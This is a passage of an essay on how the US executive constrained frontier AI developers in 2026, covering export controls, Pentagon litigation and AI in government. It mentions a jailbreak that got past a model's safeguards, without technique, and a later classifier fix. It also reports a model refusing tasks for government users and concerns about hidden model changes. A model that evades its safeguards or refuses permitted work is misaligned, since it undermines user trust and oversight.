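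Congress exempted actions under the 2018 act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Commerce therefore doesn't have to invite comments before it imposes a control, and a company can't use the APA to have a court set the control aside as arbitrary and capricious. The company would have to argue that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. This comes close to what Vermeule calls a legal black hole. Donohue finds that courts have narrowed the APA's foreign affairs exception, but that doesn't help a developer much, because this exemption is in a different statute.

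Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but not necessarily "is informed" letters (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about such letters in general, but section 4817 concerns technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. A court could have asked when the government had identified Anthropic's models this way.

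Commerce would also have had to show that letting someone use a model counts as an export. A user abroad sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

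Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's legal framework at least plausible, because controlled "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, but finds it a considerable stretch to call ordinary use of a model an export. The letter also required a licence for every foreign national, including a Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to draft a contract, although the military intelligence rule covers only certain countries.

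### The administration's security case

Anthropic's own description of the model supports the government's concern. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards. A hacker or foreign intelligence service that got past those safeguards might gain the same abilities through a consumer product.

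Sacks described the restriction as a last resort. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or take the model down, and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein quotes him as accusing the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

Officials who believed this had good reason to act that day, because ordinary rulemaking takes months and an attacker could copy a jailbreak in minutes. A detailed public explanation might also have shown attackers how to do it. Officials relaxed the restriction within two weeks, starting with organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. When a congresswoman asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the decision, Kessler testified that it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call.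 Even the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a fierce critique, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

Anthropic disputed how dangerous the jailbreak was. It found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reported that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and found both sets extraordinarily strong.

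Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders can easily check its comparison with other models. If the comparison is correct, shutting down Fable 5 did little to keep this particular help from attackers, who could have used a competitor's model. Officials might still have feared that a better jailbreak would follow and expose abilities that only Mythos had. That would have been a serious argument, but the letter did not make the government's reasoning clear, so Anthropic could not answer it.

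### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Lutnick began to relax the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start small. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default but was the best route to a wider release.

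OpenAI said it had shared the companies' names with the government, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. But a White House official told CNBC that it did not approve private companies' releases, according to a report reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report describes officials taking over from Anthropic and OpenAI the choice of who would get early access to the newest models.

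No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that officials considered uncooperative. Suppose a 12-day delay costs a company 12 units of revenue and a government shutdown would cost it 60, including lost revenue from customers who leave for good. The company should then agree to the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 20 percent risk of a shutdown. If the company remembers the first letter, the government doesn't need to send or threaten a second one.

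The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews by the early August deadline. The order classified the tests and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework. Officials still withheld the framework, and one told Axios that being unclassified did not mean they would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that on 4 August they briefed a group of companies, which agreed to the arrangement. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies not invited to the briefing might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them.

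The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that security reviews are reasonable but doubts that so much has to be secret. The government has long published the key lengths that trigger export controls on encryption while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly tell developers which abilities trigger a review without revealing how they test for them. De Mooy also wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless officials identify a legal power to restrict it and explain why.

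### Whether this amounted to licensing

A licensing system requires people to get permission before they act and penalizes those who act without it. The table compares the government's three main interventions in 2026 on both points.

| | Letter to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 launch | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was permission compulsory? | Yes, for use by any foreign national | No, the government made a request | No, according to the order |
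| Penalty for going ahead | Criminal and civil penalties | None announced | None in the order, but officials have pointed to export controls |
| Who chose the early users? | Commerce, from 26 June | OpenAI, with government approval according to Axios | Developers and officials together |
| Time limit | None | None announced | Up to 30 days of government access before other partners |
| Public criteria | None | None | None |

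The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system but the steps together did. The president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Center warns that an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other's, or hold back a company's product to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It doesn't allege that either has happened. Suspicion of favouritism was already high because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

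Critics on the right make much the same complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* suggests that officials may be using the threat of unspecified sanctions to get companies to accept supposedly voluntary agreements, a practice known as jawboning.

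The administration can fairly answer that only one company faced a compulsory requirement, and only for 18 days. A licensing system would apply to every developer and would not end when one company fixed a problem. OpenAI could have refused the government's request without breaking any law.

However, Kessler's testimony suggests that the reviews are not entirely voluntary. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. By this account, a developer may decline a review but risks a compulsory restriction by doing so.

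The government therefore kept the promise literally, since nobody used section 3 of the order to create a mandatory licence. But it broke the promise as a developer would naturally have understood it, because ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic needed a licence to keep offering its best models to much of the world. It is harder to judge how far the government controls releases now, because nobody outside the arrangement can compare the framework's terms with what officials ask of developers.

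### What ended the restriction

The official explanation is that Anthropic made the models safer. It trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the export restrictions to his department's evaluation of the remaining risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

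The order in which the models returned complicates this explanation. Lutnick released Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. He controlled that risk mainly by limiting who could use the model, rather than through the new filter on Fable 5. The filter better explains the return of Fable 5, although the government's researchers apparently thought the old safeguards were also strong.

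Lutnick's final letter listed three commitments Anthropic made in return: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also publicly promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, dedicated staff, and computing power for testing. Some of this extended work it was already doing. But the administration had accused the company of not taking its concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so officials may have valued the commitments as a sign of cooperation.

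Both sides were also under pressure to settle. Anthropic was losing business, and Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick resolution because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Allied governments had lost a tool for defending their networks. A bipartisan group of House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to demand his legal justification, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026).

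On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued to have the directive struck down. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick made his first concession three days later and withdrew the directive in full a week after the suit. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it sought from the court and avoided an early ruling on whether access to a model is an export. Avoiding that ruling would be a good reason to settle, since a loss would have deprived the government of the same power over every other developer. But the timing is the only evidence for this motive, and the talks with Anthropic had begun before the suit.

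Negotiation seems the best explanation because it accounts for both the staged release and the conditions Lutnick attached. The safeguards gave the government a reason it could defend in public. Commercial, congressional and legal pressure probably made both sides hurry, though the record does not show how much each contributed.

### What each theory predicts

Posner and Vermeule would have expected the executive to act despite the order's disclaimer, and before Congress or the courts could, which is roughly what happened in June. They would also point out that Trump delayed the order in May because of lobbying, and that the dispute ended in a bargain instead of a court ruling.

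Their theory explains the consequences less well. A president who breaks a promise should lose trust and so find it harder to get cooperation, but developers cooperated more. The June letter made the government's promise of restraint less believable and its threats more believable, and companies that fear a threat may cooperate with a president they don't trust. Most voters had no way of seeing what officials were asking for, and the relevant political audience was a few companies that needed the government's goodwill.

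Huq and the other defenders of law can point out that officials relied on a statute and a regulation rather than simply ordering Anthropic to shut down its models. They restricted only foreign nationals because export law gave them no obvious power over Americans. The letter was effective because Anthropic faced criminal penalties for ignoring it. When the government wanted OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, it made a request rather than issuing a legal order, and OpenAI could at least complain publicly.

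But in this episode the law mostly gave the executive power and did little to restrain it. There might have been real legal limits on the letter, and the customer's lawsuit might have enforced them, but the withdrawal left them untested. Pildes would expect a calculating official to stretch the law when a quick penalty is unlikely. The official risks even less if he can withdraw the order before a judge reviews it.

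In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Breaking Anthropic's pledges of cooperation had previously carried no legal penalty, but now it could bring back export controls, although Congress had never voted to make the pledges binding. Spencer Fane notes that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

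### New promises and bills since September

On 29 September, hours before he and six companies signed their voluntary accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on the technology, has since said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Developers have good reason to pay more attention to Michael's statement than to Trump's promise, because the government has already used export controls in this way.

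Commerce can publish general rules, as it did on 19 November when it expanded its controls on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that the rule sets a numerical threshold for computing power, names the countries affected and gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences. The rule took effect immediately, so companies had little chance to influence it, but they can tell whether it applies to them. It covers chips and computing power, and does not change the position on access to American models since the June letter.

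Congress had not settled that question by early December either. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious AI incident. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add transparency rules, audits and security testing. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the government emergency powers under a statute written for AI.

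Trump could veto any bill that limited his discretion over models, but he would have less reason to veto the Remote Access Security Act. If the Senate passed it too, Commerce would gain clearer authority over remote access to controlled technology, and the next developer to receive a letter like Anthropic's could lose one of its best arguments against the letter.

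## What the courts did when Anthropic sued the Pentagon

The Commerce Department withdrew its June letter before any judge had ruled on it. Two courts did rule on an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the administration, and they reached opposite results. That dispute was over Anthropic's own commitment not to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for lethal weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop both limits.

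### The two limits and the ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that included both limits, apparently without complaint. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California writes that Anthropic then agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. It thought Claude was too unreliable to kill people without supervision, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

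Defense secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier holding a veto over lawful military operations. His objection was reasonable, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Emil Michael, the under-secretary who negotiated with the company, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception. That option would have made the limits more flexible, but few commanders would want to ask a company for permission during an operation.

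On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply-chain risk under two different statutes. Lawfare found no earlier case interpreting either statute and knew of no other American company that the government had designated.

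Anthropic had kept a promise that no law required it to keep, despite an obvious incentive to give in. Yet on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum it published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which dropped its promise to pause. One likely reason it treated the two promises differently is that giving up the limits would have been a single public act, before a deadline that staff and customers were watching. The company said giving them up would "undercut Anthropic's core identity", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A pause would also have put its whole business at risk, whereas it had expected government work to bring in only several hundred million dollars a year. But Hegseth had also threatened its dealings with anyone affiliated with the department, so Anthropic risked losing more than that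 revenue by refusing.

### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains why Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could review one of the designations, but it generally can't be the first court to hear claims like the company's others. Anthropic therefore challenged the second designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in a separate case in San Francisco.

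| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
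| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

Congress wrote the first statute because it feared that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. Lin read it to cover covert attacks, not an open dispute over contract terms. Anthropic had stated its position for months and offered to help the department move to another supplier. If that made Anthropic a potential saboteur, she reasoned, the secretary could designate any company he found difficult, and the statute would no longer limit him.

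Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but he was applying a 2018 law with broader wording. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and he held that deliberately shaping a product this way is a form of manipulation. The company's "noble intentions" didn't matter because the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report in myMotherLode.

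The majority also thought the department had practical grounds for concern. Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation, based on media reports in the court record, as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In the majority's view, the refusals and the dispute made it reasonable for the department to worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

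Lin had considered this history much less significant. The refusals she examined happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use when talking with a software vendor. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

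The government first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but it abandoned that claim because Anthropic can't reach a model once the department has installed it. The remaining worry was that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it. Testing is a weaker safeguard than that suggests, since it can miss rare behaviour. If a model refuses one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of producing no refusals. But testing has the same limit for every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

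Henderson, the dissenting judge, thought the majority had misread the 2018 law. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. MeriTalk quotes her as saying that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

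The majority's best argument is that Congress could have copied "adversary" from the older statute but wrote "any person" instead. Henderson's reading fits that choice too, because an American company or a disgruntled employee can also commit sabotage. But if any deliberate change to a product is enough, as the majority reads the statute, it is unclear why Congress mentioned sabotage or malice at all. Henderson's reading therefore seems better, and it would also avoid some odd results. National Law Review points out that the government could now designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

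### Whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking

The courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, which forbids the government to punish people for protected speech, and the different wording of the statutes can't explain that disagreement. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions even without that speech.

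Lin found direct evidence of the motive. Michael's memo justifying the § 3252 designation said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The limits had been in place for about two years without anyone calling them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He is unlikely to have written that if he believed Anthropic might sabotage its own model.

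The D.C. Circuit saw the case as an ordinary contract dispute. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and the department kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. In the majority's view, the department excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential.

The timing gives the majority some support. Hegseth threatened the designation and wider bans on 24 February if Anthropic rejected the term, two days before Amodei's public refusal, although the press had been covering the dispute since January. But a contract dispute doesn't easily explain how broad the bans were. A department that only wanted a reliable supplier didn't need to stop other agencies from using Claude, or to bar its contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Since the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion,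 both courts could be right about the main motive for the measures before them. But Michael's memo lists press hostility as part of the risk, which makes it hard to believe that speech played no part in the designations.

### Notice and milder alternatives

Anthropic also complained that the government had condemned it without a hearing. Lin agreed that the Constitution required notice first unless there was a real emergency, and she saw no sign of one because the government had allowed six months to phase Claude out. Earlier notice might have made a difference, because the original case against Anthropic rested on a mistake about its access to installed models that the company could have corrected.

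The D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing held after the designation. Section 4713 normally requires notice before a designation, but it lets the secretary delay notice for an "urgent national security interest", and the majority deferred to his view that he had to act quickly. The majority also found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly. Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that the formal determination, dated 3 March, did not arrive until 19 March.

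The majority treated any procedural failings as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This reasoning favors officials who have already made up their minds. Lin took the opposite view, relying on an August 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself had refused to presume that a hearing would have been useless to a company labelled a Chinese military company.

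Both statutes also require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which everyone agreed the department was free to do. Hegseth stated in his papers that milder measures would not work, but Lin found no discussion of what those measures were or why they would fail. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under-secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

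The D.C. Circuit accepted the secretary's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude. Anthropic argued that the designation had damaged its reputation more than a cancelled contract would have. According to National Law Review, the court doubted this because Anthropic's reported value had risen above $900 billion, and it thought cancelling the contract on the same security grounds would have been just as damaging.

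Vermeule would recognise this as a grey hole. The court's April order refusing to suspend the designation fits his theory even better. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Lin demanded evidence from the same officials during the same conflict, so a crisis evidently doesn't make every judge defer.

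### What the rulings changed

Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and stopped the broadest measures. Other federal agencies could use Claude again, and military contractors could deal with Anthropic in their unrelated work. Two days before the injunction, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all", but the government still would not agree to an order against it, so it took a court order to remove the ban. Meanwhile, law firms were telling contractors to check how much they relied on Anthropic, and customers were reacting to a threat that had no legal basis.

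The government seems to have obeyed the injunction. It appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension. In August it argued that Anthropic still had its federal contracts, which Lin took as a sign that the injunction was working.

The injunction was fairly easy to obey, though. It never required the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. The government also had a new reason to want good relations with Anthropic after the company announced its Mythos model on 7 April. Later that month, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. The case therefore shows that the administration obeyed a court order when it could get much of what it wanted another way, which is easier than giving up a policy altogether.

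In Washington, the wait for a decision hurt Anthropic because even a victory would have come too late to prevent the removal of Claude. On 5 March the department had ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, and that period ended on 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Only temporary relief, which the court refused in April, could have prevented the removal.

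The surviving designation affects more than the Pentagon's own systems. The government "only had to win once", as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it. Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance" of their work for the department, but according to National Law Review, it is unclear what this covers. It might include an accounting program that runs on Claude, or a tool that the same employees use for military and civilian projects. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether to be safe, in which case the lawful ban will partly recreate the unlawful one.

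Both cases may continue. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

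The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three reversals are a limited guide unless we know how many similar requests the court refused.

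In the San Francisco case, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal of the injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's final judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that people expected another appeal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September ruling, reported no further developments.

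### The cost to Anthropic and the warning to other developers

Within weeks, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The company projected that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients.

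Anthropic made those forecasts as a litigant, and the worst of them did not come true. Its reported value rose sharply, and it went public in November. Lin would not treat this growth as proof that the measures were harmless, because her injunction had protected the company since March. But the § 4713 designation was in force all that time, so exclusion from Pentagon work alone has not severely damaged the company.

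A smaller developer might find it harder to risk designation. Suppose that keeping a limit on military use is worth 4 to a company, in the loyalty of its staff and customers, and that Pentagon contracts are worth 3. If the government can only take its business elsewhere, the company gains 1 by keeping the limit. Now suppose the government might also designate the company, costing it another 10 in lost business with contractors. The company should then give up the limit if it thinks the chance of designation is above 10 percent. The September ruling makes that threat more credible, because an openly stated limit, built into a model in good faith, can now be grounds for designation.

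Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. These fears are plausible, but they aren't evidence that any developer has dropped a limit because of the designation.

Some competitors may not have needed deterring. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the safety terms reported for that deal as "safety theater". If competitors were willing to accept "all lawful uses" anyway, the designation changed little for them. It matters more for a company that, like Anthropic, wants both to sell to the military and to keep some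 control over how its models are used.

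## Whether AI inside government weakens legal and political constraints

The Pentagon didn't want a supplier deciding which military orders its software would carry out. Human subordinates have always had some power to refuse orders. The Justice Department lawyers who prepared to resign in 2004 and the CIA officers who stopped their interrogations in 2005 restrained a president because he needed them. Posner and Vermeule's argument also depends on such people, because voters often learn of a president's misconduct from a leak or a resignation.

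*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes four risks of using AI systems in place of officials. An official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prosecution under a later president, but developers will by default build AI systems to obey. Officials also expose abuses, as they did at Abu Ghraib, while a government would design its AI to keep secrets. AI could finish an unlawful operation before a judge could stop it. And if an AI system hacked a politician's computer, investigators might struggle to show which agency was responsible.

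An unlawful operation is much harder to keep secret when many people know about it. If 100 officials know and each independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If AI did most of the work and only five people knew, the chance would be about 10 percent.

AI inside government would also weaken some of Posner and Vermeule's credibility devices. A cabinet member from the other party, like Roosevelt's Republican war secretary, is a much weaker guarantee if the important decisions happen inside an AI system that the member never sees.

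### Five ways AI could strengthen a president

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota and former Justice Department lawyer, made the broader argument in an October 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. He describes four ways AI could expand what presidents can do and a fifth that would tighten their control over the executive branch.

The first is emergency power. Past emergencies eventually ended, but AI could let foreign adversaries attack power grids and banks so often that the threat never recedes. A president might then make emergency surveillance permanent. This would weaken the time limits on emergency powers and judicial review of them, neither of which is strong now. Rozenshtein expects judges to defer, although four months after the lecture the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

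Governments have never had enough staff to pursue every offence, so prosecutors choose which cases to bring. If AI could detect every visa overstay or tax error, a president could order officials to pursue them all. Legislators set many penalties on the assumption that enforcement would be incomplete. A $1,000 fine that reaches 2 percent of offenders costs the average offender $20. Complete enforcement would raise that average fiftyfold, to $1,000, without a vote in Congress.

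Voters might resist this more than Rozenshtein suggests. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) point out that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. The greater danger may be that a president could detect everyone's offences but pursue only those of opponents.

The government could also use AI to flood public debate with its messages. The First Amendment doesn't limit how much the government itself may say. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a parent in Ohio reads that a congressional investigation threatens police funding, while the law student next door reads that it violates due process. This would damage the political check, because people can't easily unite against a breach if they disagree about what happened. In the same scenario, officials persuade platforms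 to hide news of hearings and court rulings, which the rule on government speech doesn't clearly protect. The president's opponents could use AI to write messages too.

The fourth mechanism concerns national security. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at Virginia, uses the term "double black box" for an AI system that even its designers can't fully explain, inside an agency that keeps its work secret. In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign system probes the American electricity grid at 3:47 a.m., and within three minutes an American system has disabled parts of the foreign military's network. An officer finds out at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later from CNN. Congress loses its say over the use of force, and the courts can't block an operation that is already over. But the president didn't make the decision either, so in this example the executive branch escapes control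 without the president gaining it.

The fifth mechanism would give the president that control. Under unitary executive theory, all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone who uses it. *Trump v. Slaughter* brought the law closer to that theory in 2026, but a president can have the power to fire people without knowing what nearly three million employees are doing. President Truman predicted that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein suggests that a White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then make officials clear their decisions with it. Staff would show the president a sample of the results and correct the model's mistakes. Civil servants would have much less room to delay, reinterpret or quietly ignore what the president wants.

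### Deployments and forecasts

Rozenshtein says existing legal powers and near-term technology are enough for all five mechanisms, but his examples of systems in use support much narrower claims.

| Mechanism | What Rozenshtein reports in use by October 2025 | What he forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Federal systems that block over a billion suspicious network connections a year | Constant AI attacks that justify permanent emergency powers |
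| Enforcement | Algorithms that assess thousands of calls a day to the FBI's tip line | Detection and pursuit of every violation |
| Public messaging | A Chinese company's personalised propaganda system, described in leaked documents | An American president using such a system during a scandal |
| National security | Video analysis in which 20 people do work that once took 2,000 | A cyberattack that no person specifically approved |
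| Control of officials | AI review of federal employees' emails | A model of the president's preferences that checks decisions across government |

The evidence that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, used AI to assess employees' emails is weaker than Rozenshtein's lecture implied. DOGE asked federal workers what they had accomplished each week, and Rozenshtein said in the lecture that it had used AI to judge from the answers whether each person's work was critical. In a later interview with Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he said he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got.

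These deployments show that AI lets fewer people watch and analyse much more. None shows an AI system carrying out an order that officials had refused, which is the change that would matter most for the theories of law and politics. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch, though they expect it to.

Goldsmith doubted that the government had the competence to build a presidential model within three to five years. He also asked what such a model would learn from a president who changes his mind. For example, after American forces struck an alleged drug boat a second time in September 2025, Trump later said that he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein conceded that a model trained on Trump's speeches might not have predicted this. But he replied that the model needs only to follow the president's wishes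 better than the current staff do, and that this is most likely in obscure decisions that no political appointee examines. He added that even a 10 percent increase in the president's power would matter.

Goldsmith's other objection is harder to answer. He asked why tighter presidential control would be bad if the AI also obeys the law, since voters elect the president and nobody elects the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein admitted that the argument then becomes about the unitary executive itself. He would ask supporters of any president to imagine the other party with the same power. He also said that nobody is sure how to make an AI system obey the law.

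### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

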